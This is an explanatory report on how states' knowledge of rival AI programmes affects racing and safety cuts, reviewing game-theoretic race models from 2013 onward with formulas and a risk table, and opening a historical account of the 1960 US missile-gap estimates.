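# What rivals know of each other's AI programmes, and how it affects arms races

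## Rivalry, secrecy and the question of what each side knows

States competing over a new technology rarely know how far their rivals have got, so they act on estimates. These estimates affect how fast they move and how much danger they accept. In a racing dynamic, each side speeds up, or accepts more risk, because it expects the other to do so. The expectation may be wrong, and a race can start between two sides that would both have preferred to move more slowly.

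A British army memorandum of 1903 illustrates most of the pattern. It considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money but be no worse off than before. The memorandum recommended building. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

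The present debate is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), and the main rivals are the United States and China. It centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

### Markets, arsenals and new technologies

Companies that hurry to win customers are not racing in this sense. *AI and Arms Races*, from the transatlantic security think tank CEPA, points out that the leading AI companies work for profit and are not building weapons. They can measure success in revenue and market share. A company that falls behind loses sales but can usually try again with its next product. States in a racing dynamic fear a loss they cannot reverse, and this fear makes large risks look acceptable.

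In a build-up of existing weapons, each side adds more of something that both already know how to make, and the main dangers are war and wasted money. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, distinguish this from a race to be first with a new technology, where the work itself can cause a disaster. Their examples include a Soviet biological weapons laboratory that released anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed people who had nothing to do with the programme.

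Scholars of AI mostly prefer the broader term "technology race" to "arms race". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found wide agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. A technology race can still include an arms race in military uses of AI. Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), denied that an AI arms race existed, but warned that the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

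Cutting corners is one side of the safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between working to make a technology safer and working to finish it first. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, faced an extreme form of this tradeoff. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the government to wait until the team had done more calculations and tests. The calculations made the danger look improbable, though some of the worry lasted until after the first test explosion. Such checks took time that the project could have used to try to beat Germany to a bomb, and Washington did not know how close Germany was to building one. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would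 fail.

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack anyone. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them must worry that others will attack or dominate them, so they gather power. This makes the other groups less secure, so they gather power too. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the process has no natural stopping point.

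Most later writers use Jervis's version of the idea, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbours, but Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also raid other states' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

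Jervis also stressed that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may not match how vulnerable they are. They often misjudge how other states see them. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that the new NATO treaty threatened only aggressors, and that any nation which thought it was the target should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. A government that reasons like this assumes that its rival already knows its intentions are peaceful, so it treats the rival's objections and defensive measures as evidence of hostile plans.

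Whether better knowledge would help depends on the kind of game the two sides are in. Jervis begins with Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, but one who runs off after a rabbit ruins the hunt for the rest. Every hunter prefers to stay as long as the others stay, so reliable information about the others is enough to solve the problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

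*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the AI race in the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma. It writes the security of state *i*, facing rival *j*, as

U_i = m_i − ψ·m_j, with ψ > 0,

where *m* is AI capability and ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a state that pauses for safety loses security whenever its rival carries on, and both sides push safety down to the lowest workable level. The rival's capability enters this formula only as a subtraction that the state's own choice cannot alter. The best move is therefore the same whether the rival is ahead, behind or doing nothing, and information about the rival is worth nothing. But the formula has no term for an accident that would hurt both sides, and such an accident is the main reason a state might want to slow down if it could trust the other to do the same. Anyone who thinks that knowledge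 of a rival matters has to believe that the real situation is closer to the Stag Hunt, or that a state's appetite for risk varies with the size of the gap. Jervis gives some support here: when players expect to meet again indefinitely, a Prisoner's Dilemma starts to behave more like a Stag Hunt.

He also argued that the dilemma nearly disappears when defence is at least as strong as attack and the weapons that protect a state are plainly useless for attacking others. A line of fortresses comes close to meeting the second condition. A state can then make itself safer without frightening its neighbours. Peaceful states can recognise one another by the weapons they buy, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive ones.

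Jervis admitted that the distinction between offensive and defensive preparations is often blurred in practice. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, and states that plan aggression also want fortresses. For states content with the status quo, the worst of his four possible worlds is one in which attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. He thought Europe before 1914 had a good deal in common with that world.

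General-purpose AI fits badly into this scheme and may belong in that worst world. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender to mend them or an attacker to exploit them, and its training does not determine which. Hatz cites critics of the nuclear comparison who note that AI is digital and hard to detect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that current methods of assessing its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. CEPA similarly complains that national comparisons can draw on so many statistics, with so little agreement on which matter, that a skilful selection can support any story.

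It is unclear whether AI favours the attacker. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that if states believe it does, each will fear that waiting gives the other the advantage, so both will have a reason to strike first. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's missile submarines. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superhuman system. Whether or not he is right, the fear that submarines could be found may be enough to do harm in a crisis.

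### Shared paths, parallel tracks and four unknowns

How much two rivals can learn about each other depends partly on how alike their work is. Rivals on a shared technology path use the same methods, hardware and published results, so each can interpret what the other does. Rivals on parallel tracks develop the technology separately, with different methods or equipment and little exchange. Real programmes fall somewhere between these extremes. For example, a country might use published methods to train its models on chips of its own design for secret military projects.

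The scale combines similarity and openness, which usually go together but don't have to. Two laboratories may use identical methods while keeping their latest results secret. Each then knows how to interpret evidence about the other but has little of it.

Rival programmes are hard to keep completely separate. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its heavy secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concluded that key ideas about powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe, however, that AI research has been controlled by scientists who strongly prefer open sharing, and that states may gain reasons to work faster and more secretly as the rewards become clearer.

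A government looking at a rival can be ignorant of four different things: whether a programme exists, how capable it is, what methods it uses, and what it is for. An answer to one of these questions may say very little about the rest. American leaders during the Second World War had good reason to think that Germany was working on a bomb, and could not tell how far it had got. Britain before 1914 had the opposite trouble with the German navy. It could see the ships, and the quarrel was over their purpose. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. (Jervis judged him half right, since the German fleet was in fact an anti-British instrument.)

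Knowing a rival's methods matters largely because it helps in interpreting other evidence. A large order for unusual equipment is informative only to people who know what the equipment does. A shared path ought to help most with understanding a rival's methods and, through them, its capability. It seems to help much less with finding out whether a hidden programme exists, and least with finding out its purpose. With general-purpose AI, there may not even be a settled purpose for a spy to discover, because a government can decide to put a commercial model to military use long after the company has trained it.

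Mutual ignorance means that neither side has reliable knowledge of the other's capability, methods or aims. States sometimes choose it. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss work by Meirowitz and Sartori in which states keep their capabilities private to get better bargains, even when this makes war more likely.

People usually fill gaps in what they know about a rival, and projection means filling them with one's own fears, plans or abilities. A government with a crash programme may assume that the other side has one too. Projection does not always make a rival seem threatening, since a government that cannot imagine building something may assume that nobody else can either. Rendall and colleagues expect that, without concrete evidence of superintelligent AI, many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction.

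### Washington, Beijing and the companies

The United States and China dominate the current discussion because they lead in AI development and both have nuclear weapons. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, takes them as its main case. Its contributors disagree about whether the greatest risks come from the rapid race or from the period before anyone has AGI, when nobody can be sure who is close.

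American officials already talk of an AI race. Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department, has called military AI a race in which "speed wins". According to Lawfare, a legal and security publication, he added that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. This openly favours performance in the tradeoff between safety and performance. It is much less clear whether China is in the same race. Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and conduct do not obviously show a dash for superintelligence, and that neither country has yet reached the level of secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race.

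Private companies build the most advanced AI systems, at least in the United States, and they know more about those systems than the officials who make policy on them. A company that sells access to its models shows foreign rivals part of what it can do. If it holds back its strongest system, its own government can know little more about that system than a foreign government does. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat.

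### Two claims about knowledge

One claim is that two states that build AI by the same methods can each judge roughly how far the other has come. On this view, states that build separately and in secret have to guess, and they may imagine a threat that justifies cutting safety work or turning the technology to military uses. The argument depends on three steps, any of which could fail. Separate development has to produce ignorance that spying does not repair. That ignorance has to make the rival look stronger or more hostile than it is, though it could as easily make leaders complacent. And the imagined threat has to change what leaders do, rather than justify what they had already decided.

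The main opposing claim is that the two sides may learn the truth about each other without being calmed by it. A state that finds its competitor far behind can be careful, but one that finds its competitor only a few months away has a strong reason to drop precautions that slow it down. Emery-Xu and colleagues found both effects in their formal model, and which was stronger depended on how reliably a small lead wins the race.

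The two claims are hard to separate because rivals on a shared technology path can copy each other's work as well as understand it, and copying keeps them close. The conditions that let Washington and Beijing judge each other accurately may also keep the gap between them small.

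## How knowledge of a rival changes the choice of risk

The argument that knowing more about a rival can be dangerous comes from a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI and worked out how much safety each would give up to win. They compared three versions of the race that differed only in what the teams knew about each other's ability, and found that more knowledge often meant more danger. Later models have qualified this result considerably, but many of them use the same basic elements.

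### The model of 2013

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

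A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The higher the maximum ability, µ, the more ability counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That point is enough for the weakest possible team to match the strongest possible team working at full safety if µ is 1, but it closes only a tenth of the gap if µ is 10.

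Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They suggested that real teams might reach it in small steps, each trimming its precautions in response to the others. The equilibrium is the point at which one more small cut in safety stops being worthwhile.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams face the same problem and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s·e to it, because it gets s instead of s(1 − e). But the team might have won anyway, and now it is more likely to cause a disaster when it does. That costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

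s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if µ is at least en. With two teams, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(2e), and it reaches zero once µ is as large as 2e.

Under private information, each team knows its own capability x, and knows only the range from which the others' capabilities come. With two teams, a team at x wins with probability x/µ. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own recklessness, and cutting safety costs it little. A strong team expects to win and has more to lose. The same balancing of gain and cost gives

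s(x) = x/(1 + e),

up to a maximum of 1. (With n teams the denominator is 1 + e(n − 1).) The overall risk is the average of 1 − s over all the possible winners:

1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3µ²) if it is not.

Under public information, every team knows every capability, and the thing that matters is Δ, the gap between the best team and the second best. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must accept a safety level below s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to try as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which means as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

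s = Δ/e,

or full safety if the gap is larger than e. Averaged over all the possible gaps between two teams, the risk is

1 − µ/(3e) if µ is below e, and e/µ − e²/(3µ²) if it is not.

The most capable team wins in all three cases. The safety it gives up only keeps a weaker team from overtaking it by giving up more.

### Why the safer case changes

The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

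| Spread of capability and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 0.1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| µ = 10, e = 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams that know only their own strength run a risk of 0.56, and telling each team the other's strength lowers it to 0.42. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the same disclosure raises the risk from 0.33 to 0.42.

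With two teams, the public risk depends only on the ratio of µ to e, which is 2 in both examples, so the risk is the same. The private risk depends on the ratio of µ to 1 + e, which rises from 0.67 to 1. This ratio rises because the spread of capability, µ, doubles, while the increase in enmity, e, from 0.5 to 1 raises 1 + e by only a third.

With two teams and private information, only a weak team is careless, and it wins only if its rival is weak too. The chance that both are weak shrinks with the square of µ. Under public information, the winner is careless whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong the two teams are, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to µ. By µ = 10, public information is about seven times as risky as private. Armstrong and colleagues find that for n teams and large µ, the private risk falls as 1/µⁿ and the public risk as 1/µ.

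Between friendly rivals, however, openness cuts the risk by three quarters at µ = 1 and e = 0.1. A leader that hardly minds losing can be careful if it sees that it is even slightly ahead, whereas a weak team that cannot see its rival still drops most of its precautions.

Setting the two risks equal shows where the order changes. When µ is at least 1 + e, public information is riskier if

µ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

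The journal article by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which generalises the 2013 model, has (e + 1) cubed in this condition, as does their working paper of August 2023. The cube appears to be a mistake for the square. With e = 0.5, the crossing is at µ = 1.67 using the square and µ = 2.42 using the cube. At µ = 2, the 2013 formulas give 0.19 for private information and 0.23 for public, which is consistent only with the square. The general finding that the order changes holds with either exponent.

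Secrecy cannot produce the zeros under "no information", because a state that hides its work from a rival still learns how well that work is going. Two states that know nothing of each other's progress are therefore in the private-information case. Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information case as close to the AI research of their time, when teams knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. That does not describe developers who test their own models every day, so the useful comparison for governments now is between private and public information.

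Adding teams always increases the danger in the no-information and public cases. Under private information, it increases the danger when µ is low and reduces it when µ is high, because a large field is less likely to have a weak winner. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, for example, the formulas give a risk of 0.047 for two teams and 0.040 for five.

### Luck and decisiveness

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score wins for certain, however small its lead. Research seldom works like that. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the rest of the set-up for two states but gave the weaker one a chance. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂ (again capability minus safety), the first state wins with probability

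exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

Economists call this a logistic contest function, in which m measures decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, whatever anyone does. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches the 2013 model.

Risk mostly rises with the decisiveness of the race (m), because cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning more in a more decisive race. When m is close to zero, nobody takes any risk, whether there is no information, private information or public information. As m rises, private information becomes the most dangerous case, and public information overtakes it only when the race is highly decisive. In the simulation that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, this happens at m = 6. Having no information is never riskier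 than having private information.

As m falls and luck matters more, the public risk drops faster than the private risk and ends up below it. Two states that know they are level cut deeply into safety because the smallest edge decides the race. Some luck makes that edge matter much less, so both quickly restore their precautions. Under private information, most of the danger comes from states that know they are weak and gamble to make up for it. The gap between winner and loser is usually wider there, so a little luck hardly changes anyone's prospects, and states restore their precautions more slowly.

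The crossing at m = 6 depends on the values µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. At these values, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 0.49 whether information is private or public, and a label on the working paper's version of the graph marks that equality. The two cases therefore tie at infinite decisiveness, and any difference between them at lower decisiveness comes from luck. This means the extra danger of openness above m = 6 must fade again at very high values of m. Emery-Xu and colleagues do report that the risk under public information declines mildly once m passes about 20.

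The figure of six depends on the chosen µ and e, so it should not be read as a real-world value. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness, m, is hard to measure, and suggest judging it by how certain people are. If researchers can forecast how long the remaining steps will take, or if a technology is a new version of an existing one, m is probably high. In a new field, where teams are still searching for something that works, it is probably low. Their historical examples, which include the missile and space races of the 1950s, are meant to show the pattern and do not estimate m. If they are right that decisiveness rises as a technology matures, the same disclosure could calm a race in its early years and make it worse near the end.

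In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. A moderately uncertain path of development would explain this, but so would other things, such as a wish to attract staff or customers. The example is also weak evidence about laboratories that have since become more secretive. The three researchers also warned readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

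The level of risk depends on enmity as well as decisiveness, and greater enmity never lowers it. A state may have high enmity because it already regards the other as an enemy, or because the technology is so powerful that coming second would endanger it. Even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners over a slightly better tank. Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser is running dangerous tests as well, each state bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but controls only part of the common risk, which tempts it to be less careful. Weak states can become more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the temptation outweighs this, so the overall risk rises. If one side minds a disaster less than the other, its carelessness makes the other side less careful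 too. They expect a democracy to choose less safety against an autocracy than it would against another democracy.

### Mistaken beliefs

In these models, no side holds false beliefs about its rival. Under public information, each side knows the other's capability exactly. Under private information, each side knows the true range of the other's capability, knows that every value in it is equally likely, and correctly foresees how a rival of any given capability would behave, so its guesses are right on average. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that both states know how decisive the race is. They note that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race to be decisive, but they leave that case for later work.

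The model does not support the claim that separate, secret programmes lead states to imagine threats. Private information is sometimes riskier in the model, but the extra risk comes from states that correctly know they are weak, and none of it comes from projection. In their general-audience summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the benefit of openness as preventing states from mistakenly believing that they are behind. That may well be a benefit, but the equations cannot show it because they include no such mistakes.

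The rule for public information can still show roughly what happens when a leader misjudges its rival. The following example is this report's own and is not in any of these papers. Take s = Δ/e with e = 1, so that a leader's safety equals the gap it thinks it has. Suppose a leader at 1.0 faces a rival at 0.4. If it knows the rival's position, it chooses safety 0.6 and runs a risk of 0.4. If it believes the rival is at 0.9, it chooses safety 0.1 and runs a risk of 0.9. It would have won either way, so the mistake accounts for all of the added risk.

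The opposite error, underestimating the rival, can lower the risk. Suppose the rival is at 0.9 but the leader puts it at 0.4. The leader again chooses safety 0.6, when it would have chosen 0.1 had it known the rival's true level. This gives the leader a score of 0.4, so the rival can win with any safety level below 0.5. If the rival cuts safety only as far as it needs to win, the leader loses, but the risk is about 0.5 instead of 0.9.

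This benefit is not reliable. A leader that puts the same rival at 0.85 loses to it, and the rival's safety is just under 0.05, which is a worse outcome than if the leader had known the truth. A rival that expects the leader to be well informed may drop all its precautions and win, making disaster certain. The arithmetic therefore supports part of the case against mutual ignorance, because overestimating a distant rival is harmful here. But whether secrecy is harmful overall depends on which mistakes states tend to make, which cannot be determined from a race model.

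### When the laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft marked as preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a wider gap between rivals can mean more risk, which never happens under public information in the 2013 model. Their model is a race between two players over many periods. Each player has one of three levels of knowledge, which the other can see, and has some chance of moving up a level in each period. In every period, a player may wait or deploy a version of the technology up to its own level. A more capable version is more likely to win and also more likely to cause a disaster. A version one step below a player's limit is safer, because the player understands it better. At the top level, the technology is entirely safe.

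They compared a race in which a leader at level 2 faces a laggard at level 1 with one in which the laggard has caught up and both are at level 2. While behind, the laggard can only wait or deploy something it barely understands. Once it catches up, it can deploy equally capable technology at lower risk. Which situation is more dangerous depends largely on enmity multiplied by the performance of the laggard's cruder technology, meaning the chance that using it settles the race. Under certain conditions on the other risks, the gap is more dangerous than the tie when this product is high. At middling values, the tie is more dangerous. At low values, both players wait until the technology is safe.

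A laggard with hopeless technology therefore gives up, but one that has a real chance and strongly fears losing will gamble. The 2013 model doesn't show this because its leader always wins, so a desperate runner-up never gets to use what it has built. Learning that it is far behind can give a state a reason to use a crude weapon, if losing looks intolerable and the weapon might work. Much of the case for openness rests on the idea that a state will relax when it learns this, but only some states will.

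Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work to support the claim that overestimating a rival can increase risk. In the 2022 draft, however, each player observes the other's level exactly, so no player can overestimate a rival.

In the same draft, a modest improvement in safety can make the race more dangerous. In one worked case with low enmity, players always deploy at their limit if doing so carries a disaster risk below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back, and the total risk over the whole race is lower. Cutting the risk of a technology from 18 per cent to 16 can therefore raise the total risk, because the players become willing to use it. Larger improvements do reduce the total risk, as does any improvement in a technology that the players would have used anyway.

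### Whether to race at all

A government may see its decision mainly as whether to continue its programme, rather than how much to invest in safety. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that either race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant field) or observe a moratorium. Safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. They base that figure on surveys of researchers. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let the harm of a catastrophe exceed the benefit of a safe win. They set the benefit at 1 and put no upper limit on the harm, C.

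The result depends on C, on the capability gap Δ, on how much the winner gains over the loser, and on a quantity σ called technological uncertainty. Four situations, called worlds, can arise. If C is high enough, both states pause whatever the other does, and if C is low enough, both race. Between these levels of C there is often a world of trust, where each state pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races. When one state is ahead, there can also be a world in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up, much like the gambler in the draft by Stafford and colleagues.

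In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, the formulas give two thresholds for C. When the uncertainty σ is 0.1, both states race if C is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. When σ is 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Greater uncertainty makes restraint much easier because racing adds less to a state's chance of winning.

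Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Their equations do not quite represent that, because one of the two states always wins. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). This is again the logistic contest function, with decisiveness m = 1/σ, so σ values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5. Their result therefore agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues that decisive races are dangerous, but it does not show what states would do if they doubted that superintelligence was possible.

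In this model, knowing the rival's plans changes nothing in the worlds where both states pause or both race regardless. It matters a great deal in the world of trust, but there a state needs to know whether the other will stop, which a report on the other's capability does not show. The model also assumes that both states know the gap exactly. Roussel and colleagues, citing the 2013 paper, conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium more stable. The 2013 results only partly support this. Teams that know no team's strength, including their own, are the safest, but teams that know only their own strength are sometimes in more danger than teams that know everyone's.

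### Races with more than one move

In the models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Roussel and their colleagues, the players choose only once. Real rivals can slow down, watch what happens and speed up again, so a state can use information differently, to see whether its rival has broken a bargain and respond if it has.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment. They suggested that the results might extend to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The firms can race at top speed or keep pace with safety knowledge.

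The firms' choice depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger as the constant rate of disaster that would give a race from the safety line the same value as it has under the actual risk. If this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two thresholds either outcome is possible, and the firms may race even though both would prefer not to. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

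They then assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when an internal model becomes public. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other notices. When the danger is low, the delay makes no difference, because the firms could not have kept a safe pace anyway. When the danger is high, they can keep a safe pace however long the delay. At levels in between, they can do so only if the delay is short enough. Learning of a rival's progress sooner therefore never makes a safe pace harder to keep in this model, contrary to the 2013 warning. The firms already know at the start that they are level, so they cannot later discover that the race is close, which is what caused the harm in the 2013 analysis.

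*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest of these models to describing a feared rival, and is an earlier paper from the same year. In it, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good, but each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. "Trust" is a firm's belief that the other is not this type. The paper focuses on conditions in which each firm would rather stop if the other did. With low trust, the firms race until disaster even if both are willing to stop. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or never. With high trust, two willing firms are very unlikely to race forever.

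Quicker detection makes stopping more effective, because the rival notices sooner and can follow, but it also reduces what a player loses by waiting for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, quicker detection can eliminate the outcome in which both stop early, and that outcome returns only when detection becomes very fast. The paper shows how a false suspicion about a rival's aims could ruin two cautious players. But it takes the level of suspicion as given, so it does not explain what causes projection.

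These models still leave out how a state learns about a rival's capability. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, news of that capability arrives late but is accurate. In the draft by Stafford and colleagues, the players learn about the technology but already know about each other. None of these models includes a state that starts with a wrong estimate of its rival's strength and revises it as ambiguous evidence comes in, or one that interprets the evidence to fit its original estimate. Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat the amount of information as fixed, though they note that real states choose what to reveal and what to spy on.

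The models also leave out domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues mention the American electoral cycle, which can reward decisions that harm the country in the long run. A deeper problem is that each model treats a state as a single player that both forms the estimate of the rival and chooses how much risk to run. In practice, intelligence officers, scientists, company executives and ministers may hold different estimates, and the most accurate one may not reach the person who decides.

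## How guesses about an unknown programme are formed

In August 1960 the American intelligence agencies tried to agree on how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would have ready to fire by the middle of 1963. The Director of Central Intelligence favoured 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The actual number was about 91. The agencies had much the same evidence, and none of them had identified any operational missiles outside the Soviet test range.

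The agencies disagreed because they filled the gaps in the evidence differently. One way to fill a gap is worst-case planning, which means preparing for the most dangerous rival programme that the evidence does not rule out. A more secretive rival leaves less evidence to rule anything out, so the worst case becomes worse. Another is mirror-imaging, a form of projection in which analysts assume that the rival will do what their own side would do. Projection can lead analysts to either overestimate or underestimate a rival.

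### The missile gap

The Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957, and the Sputnik satellites followed within weeks. In December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a "crash" effort. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, dates the missile-gap controversy from that judgement. For the next four years, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles.

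The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to encourage them. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite his boast of October 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. The CIA's analysts had heard many of his boasts before and had little new evidence of their own, yet a CIA paper of June 1959 accepted mass production as fact. The bluff was easier to believe because the Soviets had in fact flown the missile. According to Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, it also suited Americans who wanted a bigger military budget or a different party in the White House.

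In August 1959 a panel of outside experts did test the belief against evidence, by comparing the number of Soviet missile test flights with its own forecast. It had expected 20 to 30 flights since its last meeting, but there had been 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies dropped the idea of a crash effort. But the panel still assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely, and thought they might have as many as 400 or 500 by late 1962.

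The agencies had no launch sites to count, so they based their next estimate, approved in February 1960, on what Soviet factories could produce. They estimated 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, with the low figure assuming the output of one plant and the high figure the output of two. For mid-1963 the agencies forecast 350 to 450, but the Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, forecast 640. Walsh accepted that there was no crash programme. His forecast was higher because he thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority, while the other agencies thought it would settle for a force that could deter an attack or strike first if one seemed imminent.

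Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. His predecessor had said a year earlier that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senators did not welcome the change. When Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, appeared before two committees a week later, their chairman, Lyndon Johnson, asked why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles replied that the new figures also rested on better evidence.

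### Launch sites that nobody could find

In the spring of 1960 a working group from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four others as possible. The Air Force argued that so few sites had been found because American intelligence was missing the critical evidence. This argument had some basis, since U-2 spy planes had not photographed large areas of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy.

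Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, found the lack of evidence harder to dismiss. They had asked American contractors what deploying missiles required and worked out that a large Soviet force would need many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. Gaps in the photography might hide the launch sites but could hardly hide every sign of such a large effort. This kind of mirror-imaging was sound because a missile base needs concrete and railways in any country, but it is much riskier to assume that a rival has the same aims.

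Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a failed search should count. Suppose an analyst thinks a large hidden force is as likely as not, and a search would miss such a force with probability q. If there is no force, the search is certain to find nothing. After an empty search, the probability of a large force becomes

q/(1 + q).

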